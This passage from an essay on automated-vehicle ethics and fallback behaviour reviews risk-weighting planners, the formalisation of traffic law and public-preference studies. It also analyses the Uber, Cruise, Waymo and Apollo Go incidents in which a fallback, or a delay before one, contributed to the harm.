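Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised this weighted-sum approach in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to the summary of the debate in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), some of the principles have lost their original context and can directly conflict. The results support this, since maximin and equality led to very different outcomes. Even if a weighted sum is meant to settle such conflicts, its weights still need a justification, which adding up principles from rival moral theories does not provide.

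Tolksdorf and colleagues object instead that Geisslinger's planner estimates risk only from the automated vehicle's point of view. They give the example of a vehicle that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in. The planner may correctly rate this manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver doesn't know that it is. Their point about what other people can see and predict is sound, but their claim that the planner also ignores differences in severity seems unfair, because its harm formula gives the lighter party the larger $\Delta v$.

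One study tested three planners in 683 simulated scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions. An egoistic planner minimised the risk to the vehicle, an altruistic one minimised the risk to other road users, and a collective one minimised the average of the two. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one reduced the risk cost to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and raised the vehicle's own by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. The altruistic planner had the highest overall risk because it exposed the vehicle itself to so much.

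This result is partly expected, since a planner that minimises collective risk should do well when scored on collective risk. The researchers also assigned by hand how uncertain other drivers were about the vehicle, and the results are estimated risks, not injuries. Still, the poor result for altruism suggests that always putting other people first can create as much unnecessary collective risk as always putting the occupants first.

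### Turning traffic law into code

Even when traffic law takes priority, planning software can follow a rule only if someone has translated it into conditions the software can check. Henry Prakken, a Dutch researcher on artificial intelligence and law, examined this difficulty in a 2017 case study of Dutch traffic law. He found the features that have long made law hard to write as software: exceptions, conflicts between rules, vague terms, changes in the law and a reliance on common sense.

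The Dutch Road Traffic Act, for instance, forbids behaviour that causes or may cause danger on the road, or that obstructs or may obstruct traffic. Almost any manoeuvre, including stopping, "may" cause danger. In the fallen-load example, waiting breaks no rule about road markings but might breach this general duty, so even the "Legal" column could be disputed.

Legal exceptions are hard to handle because a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. A driver may conclude that crossing a solid line is illegal, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that the lane is blocked. In ordinary logic, adding a fact never cancels something already proved. Researchers in Prakken's field have developed logics in which it can, along with methods that weigh arguments for and against a conclusion or compare a new case with decided ones. These approaches suit a judge, who has time to deliberate, better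 than a planner that works in tenths of a second.

Many engineers use temporal logic instead, which describes what must hold over time. A simplified rule for crossing a solid line might read

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{cross}\rightarrow(\text{blocked}\wedge d\ge d_0)\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times". The rule allows the vehicle to cross only while its lane is blocked and the distance $d$ to the nearest oncoming vehicle is at least $d_0$. With signal temporal logic, the planner can also compute by how much a trajectory meets or misses the condition. If $d_0$ is 80 metres and the oncoming car is 75 metres away, the shortfall is 5 metres. A minimum-violation planner can compare this shortfall with the violations on other trajectories.

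All the legal difficulty is now in defining "blocked" and $d_0$. A broken-down van blocks the lane, while a car waiting at a red light does not, although both are stationary. The engineer has to define that difference using things the sensors can detect. If the engineer coded only the British exception for passing a stationary vehicle, the car would get stuck behind a fallen load, because a load is not a vehicle. A human driver would understand that the purpose of the exception also covers the load, or would rely on another exception.

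Researchers have formalised substantial parts of traffic law in this way, including German rules for motorways in 2020 and for junctions in 2022. These parts are easier to formalise because safe distances, speed limits and rights of way already resemble measurements. Even if a planner proves that its trajectory satisfies a formal rule, only a lawyer or a court can judge whether that rule matches the law.

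Several recent systems apply traffic law more directly. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of such methods, describes a system by Han and colleagues that identifies the scene, retrieves the relevant rules from a database and removes every manoeuvre that would break them. Like other hard constraints, this filter may leave no manoeuvre available. In another system, by Cai and colleagues, a language model interprets the retrieved rules, separates binding law from advice, and gives the planner a recommendation with a plain-language explanation.

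A language model can probably treat a fallen load like a broken-down van, which the coded exception could not. Using one also makes it easier to adapt to local rules, because developers can change the database without rewriting the planner. However, a fluent explanation does not prove that the interpretation is right, and the model may be wrong in the rare cases where no one has checked its answers. It seems safer to use the model to choose among trajectories that already have a verified stop than to rely on it alone to decide when the vehicle may break a rule. This limits the damage from a bad interpretation but still relies on the assumptions behind the verified stop.

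## What surveys and driving-simulator studies show about people's preferences

One way to choose the weights and rankings in planning software is to ask the people who will share the road with the vehicles. Geisslinger took the weights for one setting of his planner from a survey. But people's answers depend heavily on the question, and what they do in a moving car can differ from what they say they want.

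### Approving of one car and buying another

The best-known surveys are by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015; published in *Science* in 2016). They ran six online surveys of US residents, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid 25 cents each. In most scenarios, the car could save pedestrians only by sacrificing its occupants.

| Study | People | Question | Result |
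|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76 per cent said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Does the answer depend on how many pedestrians the car saves? | 23 per cent approved of the sacrifice for one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy each kind of car, if a relative is riding with you? | Median of 50 out of 100 for a car that protects passengers, 19 for one that minimises deaths |
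| 4 | 267 | How would you divide 100 points between algorithms? | A car that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality and 33 for buying it |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average agreement stayed below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Would you buy a car if the government required this? | Median likelihood of 21 with the rule, 59 without it |

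Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because people want others to drive cars that minimise deaths but are tempted to buy cars that protect themselves. They use studies 5 and 6 to argue that discouraging people from buying automated vehicles could lead to more deaths.

That forecast is less convincing than the moral answers, because participants had no price or safety record to consider, and even the car that protected its passengers got a median of only 50. The researchers describe the answers as public feeling at the very beginning of a new issue. The low approval for sacrificing one passenger to save one pedestrian is also weak evidence for occupant priority, because the car had to swerve to save the pedestrian, and some participants may have objected to the swerve rather than to the passenger's death.

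The Moral Machine, an online game from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put similar dilemmas to a much larger public. In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues reported on almost 40 million choices by players around the world. Players tended to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They only slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers, but more strongly favoured people who were crossing legally. The players were volunteers, so the sample's size does not make it representative.

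The game also gave players only two options. In a 2020 study, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people answer that the car should treat both sides equally, and many did, including when the two sides differed in personal characteristics such as sex. A forced choice can therefore make a weak or reluctant preference look like a demand for discrimination. A designer who adopts equal treatment still needs to give the car a rule, such as staying in its lane, for when it cannot avoid both people.

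The preference for fewer deaths also seems to appear outside questionnaires. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), participants chose whom to spare while driving a virtual car. They generally spared the larger group, and the other conditions, including one that implied sacrificing themselves, had limited influence. Nobody was in real danger, which probably made self-sacrifice easier to choose.

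### When the outcome is uncertain

In all these dilemmas, people know who will die, which a vehicle in a fallback never knows. Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, came much closer to a real fallback in two experiments with 1,638 people. According to Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?*, participants chose whether an automated vehicle facing a collision should stay in its lane and brake, or swerve, when either manoeuvre could hit another road user. Some participants were told how likely each collision was, while others had to judge without knowing.

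When participants knew the probabilities, their choices varied considerably with them. Their choices varied less when the probabilities were unknown, and braking in the lane served as a default. Some preferred braking even when it did not minimise the expected loss. In an invented example, braking leaves a 50 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian ahead, and swerving leaves a 30 per cent chance of hitting a bystander just as hard. Swerving would minimise the risk, but a person with this default may still want the car to brake.

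In the second experiment, participants judged a vehicle after it had hit somebody. The bad outcome affected their view of staying in the lane less than it affected their view of swerving. A manufacturer could take this as a reason to brake by default, since people would more readily forgive a vehicle that hit someone while braking than one that did so while swerving.

The preference has at least two possible explanations. People may think it worse to endanger a bystander by swerving than to leave someone already in the car's path in danger, which is close to D'Amato and colleagues' rule against drawing others into an emergency. Or they may expect cars to brake and trust a familiar manoeuvre when they lack information, in which case the preference could change once they learn about the risks of stopping. The experiments compared a possible victim in the lane with one beside it, so they do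 not show whether people would still favour braking with a lorry close behind.

Most of the risk a vehicle distributes among road users comes from ordinary driving, where a crash is unlikely whatever the vehicle does. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked nearly 11,000 people in eight countries to choose where in its lane an automated vehicle should drive when other road users were nearby. A position further from a cyclist, for example, may be closer to a lorry. In every country, most people considered the severity of a crash as well as its probability, rather than simply choosing the position where a crash was least likely.

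Some invented numbers show the difference. In the middle of its lane, a car has a 1 in a million chance of hitting a lorry and a 2 in a million chance of hitting a cyclist. If it moves towards the lorry, the first chance rises to 4 in a million and the second falls to 1 in a million. The total chance of a collision rises from 3 to 5 in a million. But if hitting the cyclist is ten times as harmful as hitting the lorry, the expected harm falls from $1+20=21$ to $4+10=14$. The people who weighed severity were therefore reasoning much like a planner that minimises $R(a)$.

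Krügel and Uhl also found that the social dilemma disappeared in these everyday situations, and that people gave cyclists no more protection than their vulnerability justified. This seems to me the best survey evidence for counting everyone's risk equally, but participants only moved a car in a diagram, and accepting a slightly larger share of a tiny risk is much easier than agreeing to die.

### Whether the car should break a traffic rule

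The most detailed recent evidence on rule-breaking comes from three British experiments reported in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2026). Participants read nine short illustrated stories. In some, the vehicle faced an emergency, such as a pedestrian or a deer in the road. In others, there was time to decide, for instance when the vehicle was stuck behind a cyclist or an ambulance needed to get past. In each experiment, half the participants were told that the vehicle was driven by an automated system with an "impeccable safety record", and half that it was driven by a professional driver with the same record.

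In the first experiment, with 129 people, the vehicle crossed a broken white line, which is legal if the driver judges it safe. In the second, with 152, it crossed solid double lines past a no-overtaking sign. In the third, with 171, it braked or waited rather than cross the solid lines. Each story ended well or badly because of something the driver could not have foreseen, such as a car backing out of a driveway. Participants then rated the driver's blame from 0 to 10. The table gives the averages for automated and human drivers together.

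| What the vehicle did | Bad outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed a broken line | 3.92 | 2.15 |
| Crossed solid double lines | 5.49 | 2.90 |
| Stayed behind solid double lines | 3.54 | 1.52 |

Luck affected blame more than legality did. After a collision, crossing the solid lines instead of the broken one added about 1.6 points of blame. When the crossing was illegal, a collision instead of a near miss added about 2.6 points. In the first two experiments, even the better outcome was a near miss, which an engineer would treat as a warning.

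Participants blamed the automated system more than the human both for crossing the solid lines (4.54 versus 3.86) and for refusing to cross them. The two averages printed for refusing do not fit the paper's other results, which imply a gap of about 0.6 points. A simple wish for machines to obey the law does not explain this pattern, because participants should then have blamed the system less than the human for refusing. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the extra blame by choosing strict obedience.

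Willingness to use automated vehicles followed a similar pattern. It fell after stories in which the vehicle broke the law and crashed, but not after near misses. It also fell when the vehicle obeyed the law and the outcome was bad.

The rows of the table come from separate groups of people, and the bad outcomes differed between experiments. In the third experiment, a bad outcome could be a traffic jam, whereas in the other two it was always a collision with minor injuries. The lower blame for staying in the lane is therefore only weak evidence that people prefer it.

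Zhang and colleagues treat crossing solid double lines as illegal in all circumstances, but British rules allow drivers to cross them to avoid an accident, so some of the swerves in the second experiment were probably lawful. The experiment still shows how people react to a manoeuvre they believe is illegal. This is useful because most witnesses to a real swerve will not check whether an exception applies.

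Zhang and colleagues recommend stricter conditions for illegal manoeuvres than for unusual legal ones, so that a vehicle breaks a rule only when doing so is absolutely necessary and extremely safe. This policy is reasonable, but the blame ratings alone are not enough to justify it.

### What drivers do when the car starts to stop

When an automated car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, its owner may be sitting behind a functioning steering wheel. At level 4 the driver may be reading or working, so the manoeuvre can come as a complete surprise. Cortez, Large and Burnett (2021) studied this problem in a driving simulator at the University of Nottingham. In *What Just Happened?*, they point out that it was unclear whether drivers would expect to intervene, whether they would try to, and what would happen if they did.

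For the dissertation *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* at the Technical University of Munich, Karakaya (2024) first ran a video survey in which 49 people rated ways for a car on a three-lane motorway to respond to an obstacle. They preferred changing lanes to stopping, and moving left to moving right (traffic in Germany overtakes on the left). If the car had to stop, they wanted it to stop on the hard shoulder. When the car was in the right-hand lane, about 12 per cent chose a stop in the lane and about 37 per cent chose a stop on the shoulder.

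In the second study, 56 people used a moving simulator. The car announced each manoeuvre with a sound, a spoken message and a display, and could complete it without help. About 64 per cent of the drivers still intervened in at least one of two manoeuvres, on average six seconds after the announcement began. Most of them overtook the obstacle on the left. Some did not notice traffic coming up behind, and four crashed.

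Karakaya expected that blocking the drivers' controls would reduce the danger. For one group he disconnected the pedals but, for technical reasons, not the steering wheel. These drivers intervened about as often as the others, forcing the wheel against the car's own steering, and had more crashes and other dangerous events in total. He concludes that a manufacturer who wants to prevent intervention must also disconnect the wheel, which requires steering without a mechanical link.

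In interviews, the main reason participants gave for intervening was that they wanted a different manoeuvre. Simple misunderstanding does not explain these results, because before the drive participants took a short quiz on the car's messages, had any wrong answers corrected, and experienced a practice manoeuvre. Confusion about responsibility may still contribute. Karakaya cites research showing that drivers tend to recognise only three broad levels of automation, with SAE level 3 falling in the middle one and level 4 in the highest.

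Better information helped drivers but did not stop them from taking over. In a third study, 36 drivers saw the car's planned path projected onto the road ahead, and on one of their two drives the display also recommended what to do. About 73 per cent intervened at least once, with or without the recommendations. When the middle lane was occupied, the share who still went left fell from 70 per cent without the recommendations to 21 per cent with them, and more stopped on the shoulder or passed on the right.

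In the last study, 35 people drove manually behind automated cars that met an obstacle. They coped best when the automated car stopped on the shoulder and worst when it stopped in its lane. Their performance fell in between when it swerved left, imitating a driver taking over. Stopping on the shoulder therefore suits both an automated car's passengers and the drivers behind it better than stopping in the lane.

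Participants in Meder and colleagues' experiments instead favoured braking in the lane, but there a swerve might hit a bystander, while the Munich drivers had several seconds and often a free lane beside them. People seem to want a car to brake when a crash is imminent, but to go round an obstacle when they think there is room.

The Munich studies are small, and each used a motorway scenario with a visible obstacle. If the car were stopping on an open road because of a sensor fault, drivers might take over for other reasons or not at all. The simulated automation never failed, nobody risked injury, and Karakaya says the crash frequencies do not apply to real roads.

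Even so, a designer who minimises risk has to include the driver's reaction. Let $u$ be the probability that the driver intervenes, and $H_0$ and $H_1$ the expected harm without and with an intervention. A manoeuvre then has an expected harm of

$$(1-u)H_0+uH_1$$

Suppose stopping in the lane causes a harm of 10 if the driver does not intervene and 40 if the driver grabs the wheel, which 60 per cent of drivers do. The expected harm is $4+24=28$. If the car carefully passes the obstacle instead, the harm is 15 without an intervention and 40 with one, but only 10 per cent of drivers intervene, so the expected harm is $13.5+4=17.5$. With these invented numbers, passing is safer when a person is in the driver's seat, even though it is more harmful than stopping if nobody intervenes. In a robotaxi without a steering wheel, the probability of intervention, $u$, is zero, so stopping is better.

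### Letting preferences guide design

The case for using public preferences is strongest where the law leaves a choice to the manufacturer, because the people who bear the risk have a claim to be heard. According to AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*, a team that includes Veljko Dubljević of North Carolina State University hopes to train vehicles on moral judgements about low-stakes driving decisions, gathered using a method the team has tested on philosophers.

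However, a popular rule can still be unfair. The Moral Machine's players preferred to spare the young, but German law forbids vehicles from giving them priority. A majority who rarely cycle could also vote to put more risk on cyclists. Designers should not follow preferences that conflict with equal protection.

Surveys also cannot measure people's preferences about specific unanticipated situations, because a researcher has to anticipate a situation to ask about it. People can still say which general rule they would accept, such as braking when the probabilities are unknown, but they cannot check in advance what that rule will lead to in a case nobody has imagined.

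The answers would also be more useful if they depended less on whether a decision happened to turn out well. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking people to judge a vehicle's decision before they learn the outcome, then comparing those answers with judgements made afterwards. Designers should give more weight to the earlier judgements, because planning software also has to choose before the outcome is known.

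## Investigations of crashes and mass stoppages in which fallback behaviour played a part

Crash investigators start from a real bad outcome and work back to the choices engineers made beforehand, whereas survey participants judge imagined decisions. In two crashes and two mass stoppages between 2018 and 2026, a fallback, or a delay before one, contributed to the harm. The evidence is uneven. A federal agency investigated the Uber crash, consultants hired by Cruise investigated the Cruise crash, and Waymo published its own account of its stoppage. Only the basic facts of the Wuhan stoppage are clear.

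### Uber in Tempe: a second without braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not assign legal fault, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was driving itself at about 45 mph with a paid operator in the driver's seat.

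The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The car could have stopped in less than half that distance, but its software did not predict that she would cross its path.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
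| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been. Without that record, it treated an unknown object as stationary and usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. The repeated reclassification was a sign that the system could not interpret the scene. Slowing the car at that point would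 have given more time to correct the error.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called action suppression, for any hazard that required braking that was harder than 7 m/s² or began very abruptly. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

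Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres. Needless hard braking endangers the people behind, and other drivers had run into the back of Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents recorded in the preceding 18 months. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable. Its stronger criticism was that, after the delay, if braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent a collision, the car would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. In this crash, the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

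When the system recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. To keep braking smooth, Uber also capped its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so it took 1.4 seconds to reach full force. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking without the delay would have cut the impact speed only to about 35 mph under this cap, but to about 23 mph under the 20 m/s³ cap that Uber adopted later. These figures ignore any lag in the brakes, but they suggest that removing the delay alone would have achieved little.

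The operator was the intended fallback. A television programme was streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and she looked down from about six seconds before impact until one second before. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to guard against the inattention that automation encourages. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked recordings from the operator-facing cameras.

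The one-second delay could help only an operator who was already reacting when it began. Many drivers need two seconds or more to respond to something unexpected, so an operator who looked up at that point would have had too little time. Uber's design therefore relied on the operator to watch the road continuously and notice the danger before the software detected it.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its automatic braking prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but track tests by a British research centre also found that the standard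 car could avoid a similar collision or slow down greatly.

After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. The updated software kept an object's history when its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Volvo's systems stayed on. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 mph. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but a false alarm is also less dangerous at that speed.

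### Cruise in San Francisco: moving after the crash

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She had left the robotaxi's lane but stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her at about 22 mph, throwing her in front of the robotaxi, and then fled.

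In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from the investigations Cruise commissioned. The woman landed about 21 feet in front of the robotaxi 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Braking at that moment would have narrowly avoided her, but the robotaxi sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. A front wheel ran over her. The vehicle stopped with her underneath 1.78 seconds after the impact, then began to pull over one twentieth of a second later.

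The vehicle dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her body resisted the movement and made a wheel spin. The system treated this as a problem with the vehicle's motion and slowed to a stop 8.8 seconds after the impact, without having recognised that a person was trapped. Without the wheel slip, the vehicle might have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the vehicle was already moving by then.

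The vehicle was designed to make an emergency stop and stay there after some collisions, and to pull over to the outermost lane after others. Cruise says its system classified this impact as a side collision, which led the vehicle to pull over. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but the system did not recognise this because of an error in its map.

The system stopped for an unidentified obstacle that it treated as a possible person. Its collision detector used an inaccurate position for that obstacle because the robotaxi's own body partly hid the woman from its lidar just before impact. Her feet and lower legs stayed visible to one of the side cameras throughout, but the system did not keep tracking them.

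The investigation found no hardware or software fault in the narrow sense, which makes the crash a good example of an unanticipated situation. Koopman quotes Cruise staff who called the sequence an "insane hypothetical", and replies that developers' opinions about what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. That seems right, because someone ending up under a vehicle after a collision is an ordinary enough hazard to plan for, even though nobody could have listed this exact sequence in advance.

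Koopman also criticises the robotaxi's driving before the impact. It more than doubled its speed while the woman was still crossing its lane, because it predicted she would be out of the way in time. He points out that California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down. The system also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but did not account for what would happen to her if they collided. The engineers Cruise hired doubted that a reasonable human driver could have avoided hitting her. But they accepted that an attentive driver would have investigated after the impact before driving on.

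The pull-over was supposed to lead to a minimal risk condition. Koopman objects that a vehicle should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it. He recommends that the vehicle wait briefly for remote assistance after detecting a collision. He suspects that Cruise may have been reluctant to add this wait because its stranded vehicles had been criticised so much for blocking traffic.

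A short calculation supports the wait. If standing in a live lane carries a one in 10,000 chance of a crash per minute, as in an earlier example, a 30-second wait adds a risk of one in 20,000. If driving over a trapped person is as harmful as that crash, waiting is better whenever the chance that somebody is trapped exceeds one in 20,000. After a collision with something that may be a pedestrian, the chance is surely higher. The threshold would be higher on a motorway, where standing still is more dangerous, but it would still be low.

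According to NHTSA, Cruise then changed the behaviour through a recall of 950 vehicles, filed on 7 November 2023. After certain collisions, including with a pedestrian low on the ground, the vehicles might try to leave traffic when they should have remained stationary. The recall corrected the choice between these two existing fallbacks, so the vehicles could presumably still pull over after other collisions. The protection this gives depends on how well the updated software recognises a dangerous collision.

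California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The regulator said one reason was that Cruise had not told it that the vehicle dragged the woman. Cruise says its staff played or tried to play the full video to officials but did not describe the dragging aloud, and that connection problems probably disrupted the video in three meetings. The company's first written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. If the inquiries had stopped at that report, the fallback would be missing from the record, and the crash would have looked like an unavoidable collision followed by a safe stop. Koopman therefore advises readers to assume that even the later reports, which Cruise paid for, present the company as favourably as possible.

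### Waymo in San Francisco: too many requests at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic signals across the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a vehicle also sends a remote worker a request to confirm its choice before it goes.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the power outage. But the outage also caused a surge in confirmation requests, which created a backlog, and some vehicles added to the congestion while they waited for answers. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) describes taxis that froze and caused traffic jams.

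Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and says they worked well in smaller outages. Asking for confirmation is sensible for a single vehicle, because the wait is short and a person may notice something the system has misread. But it depends on somebody being free to answer, which can't be assumed during a city-wide power cut because every vehicle in the area meets the same problem within minutes.

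An invented fleet shows how quickly this happens. It has 500 vehicles, and each needs a remote answer once every 100 minutes of driving, which produces about five requests a minute. Ten workers who take a minute over each request can answer ten a minute, so they have plenty of spare capacity. In a power cut, each moving vehicle asks once every 20 minutes. The fleet now generates 25 requests a minute, and the queue grows until so many vehicles are stationary that the rest generate only ten. If $N$ is the size of the fleet, $c$ the number of answers per minute and $\tau$ the driving time between requests, the number of vehicles left waiting settles at about

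$$W=N-c\tau$$

whenever this is above zero. Here it is $500-10\times20=300$. With ten answers a minute, each of those vehicles waits about half an hour, for a question that takes one minute to answer.

Doubling the staff would leave 100 vehicles waiting for about five minutes each, and halving the requests per vehicle would leave the same number waiting for about ten. The company would need 25 workers to clear the queue entirely, or vehicles that sent a request no more than once every 50 minutes. Companies can hardly keep that many extra people on duty for a rare event, so it would be cheaper to have the vehicles send fewer requests.

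A commentary published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society observed that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, and that clearing the jam might require releasing particular vehicles first. A company that handles each vehicle separately may not release them in the right order. In a line of five, answering the last vehicle's request achieves nothing until the first vehicle has moved. If confused street scenes also doubled the time per answer in the earlier example, the number waiting would rise from 300 to 400 and the wait from 30 minutes to 80.

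As the outage continued, Waymo suspended its service in the area and told its vehicles to pull over and park so it could return them to their depots in waves. This was also a fleet-wide fallback, but Waymo chose when to start it and directed the vehicles out of traffic. The company also began a software update that gives vehicles information about regional outages so they can cross junctions with unlit signals more decisively. It promised better emergency planning and further training for first responders.

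With fewer confirmations, the vehicles block fewer junctions, but remote workers have less opportunity to catch mistakes. The effect on road safety depends on how often those workers had been correcting the vehicles, which Waymo's account does not include. If they almost always approved what the vehicle proposed, Waymo can safely drop many of the confirmations. But if they often changed the decision, the update shifts some risk from people stuck in traffic to people crossing the junction.

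The design also needs a rule for when a vehicle gets no answer. The vehicle could wait a fixed time, then cross slowly if its own checks found the way clear, and otherwise turn off and park. If flooding closed lanes across a German city, the supervisors who approve manoeuvres under the 2021 Act could become a bottleneck, as Waymo's remote staff did.

### Apollo Go in Wuhan: stopping in the middle lane

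On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan, some in the middle lane of a ring road.

Those facts make separate faults very unlikely, though they do not identify the cause. Suppose each of 500 vehicles has a one in 1,000 chance of stopping in any hour, independently of the others. On average, one vehicle stops every two hours, and five or more stop in the same hour only about once in 6,000 hours. It is practically impossible for 100 to stop together by coincidence. The vehicles almost certainly shared something that failed or triggered the same response, such as a mobile network, a central server, a map service or a software release.

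How to prevent another stoppage depends on the cause. If the vehicles lost a connection that they did not need for driving, the remedy is to let them continue to a safer place without it. If a faulty software release impaired the driving itself, an immediate stop may have been the best available response, and the remedy is to install new releases on a few vehicles at a time. In either case, more remote staff would help only if they could still communicate with the vehicles.

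A safety analysis of a single vehicle can miss this kind of event. Engineers might correctly calculate that traffic can pass one robotaxi stopped in the middle lane, and that help will arrive in ten minutes. But three vehicles stopped side by side close a three-lane road, and the recovery crew may be dealing with dozens of others. The harm from 100 simultaneous stops can therefore be much greater than 100 times the harm from one. A developer who minimises $R(a)$ for each vehicle on the assumption that the rest of the fleet is working will underestimate the danger.

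A stop on a ring road also endangers the passengers. If they stay in the vehicle, another driver may hit it from behind, and if they get out, they have to cross moving traffic. At a junction in a congested city centre, passengers can usually walk away.

### Who bore the risk

The table shows the priority each design served in practice. A design can favour one group over another without the company having chosen that.

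| Case | What the vehicle did | What this favoured | Who bore the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Delayed braking and relied on the operator | Smooth driving, and protection from needless hard braking for people in the car and behind it | The pedestrian ahead |
| Cruise, 2023 | Pulled over after a collision | Clearing the lane | The pedestrian under the vehicle |
| Waymo, 2025 | Waited at some dark junctions for confirmation | Caution about crossing | Passengers and other people held up by the congestion, including anyone waiting for an emergency crew |
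| Apollo Go, 2026 | Stopped, in some cases in the middle lane | Ending the trip at once | Passengers and the drivers approaching from behind |

Occupant priority explains little here. The Cruise vehicle was empty, and stopping in the middle of a ring road protects passengers poorly. Legal priority fits Waymo's treatment of dark signals, but the vehicles that waited could lawfully continue and were seeking confirmation that it was safe. The designs look more like rough attempts at risk minimisation, in which engineers chose a response that would usually do the least harm and the vehicle applied it when it detected the type of event the response was meant for.

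In the two crashes, better information would have helped more than a different ranking of priorities. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, Uber's system did not predict that the woman would be in the car's path, so even a planner that gave her life absolute priority would have had no reason to brake for her. After that, risk minimisation would have favoured braking at once. If Cruise's system had identified that a person was under the vehicle, all three priorities would have allowed it to stay still, and risk minimisation would have required it to. The mass stoppages showed that a planner can rank the options correctly for one vehicle and still cause harm if hundreds of others make the same choice.

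These cases are good evidence about mechanisms because a single event proves that a failure can happen. A vehicle can drag someone while trying to reach a safer place, and vehicles can block junctions when too many take the same precaution at once. Engineers can test for both failures without knowing how common they are.

These four cases cannot show how often fallbacks cause harm. They all came to attention because something had gone wrong, and a fallback that ends without incident at the kerb is rarely investigated. The systems are also too different to pool, since Uber's was an experimental car with a person at the wheel and the others were commercial robotaxis running newer software.

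Waymo's figure of 7,000 dark signals successfully crossed does not give a failure rate, because the company did not publish how many vehicles stalled or for how long. One stall for every 100 successful crossings would have meant 70 stalls blocking the road, enough to seriously disrupt a city already close to gridlock.

Knowing the distance driven would not help much in estimating the rate of rare crashes either. If one vehicle in a fleet has dragged a pedestrian in five million miles of driving, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one such crash per 200 million miles to one per 900,000. A useful estimate would need a record of every fallback, including the harmless ones, with its cause, where the vehicle stopped and how long it stayed there. The UN reporting proposals would not provide such a record, since they leave out stops in unsafe places.

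## Robotaxis at emergency scenes, police-controlled junctions and closed lanes

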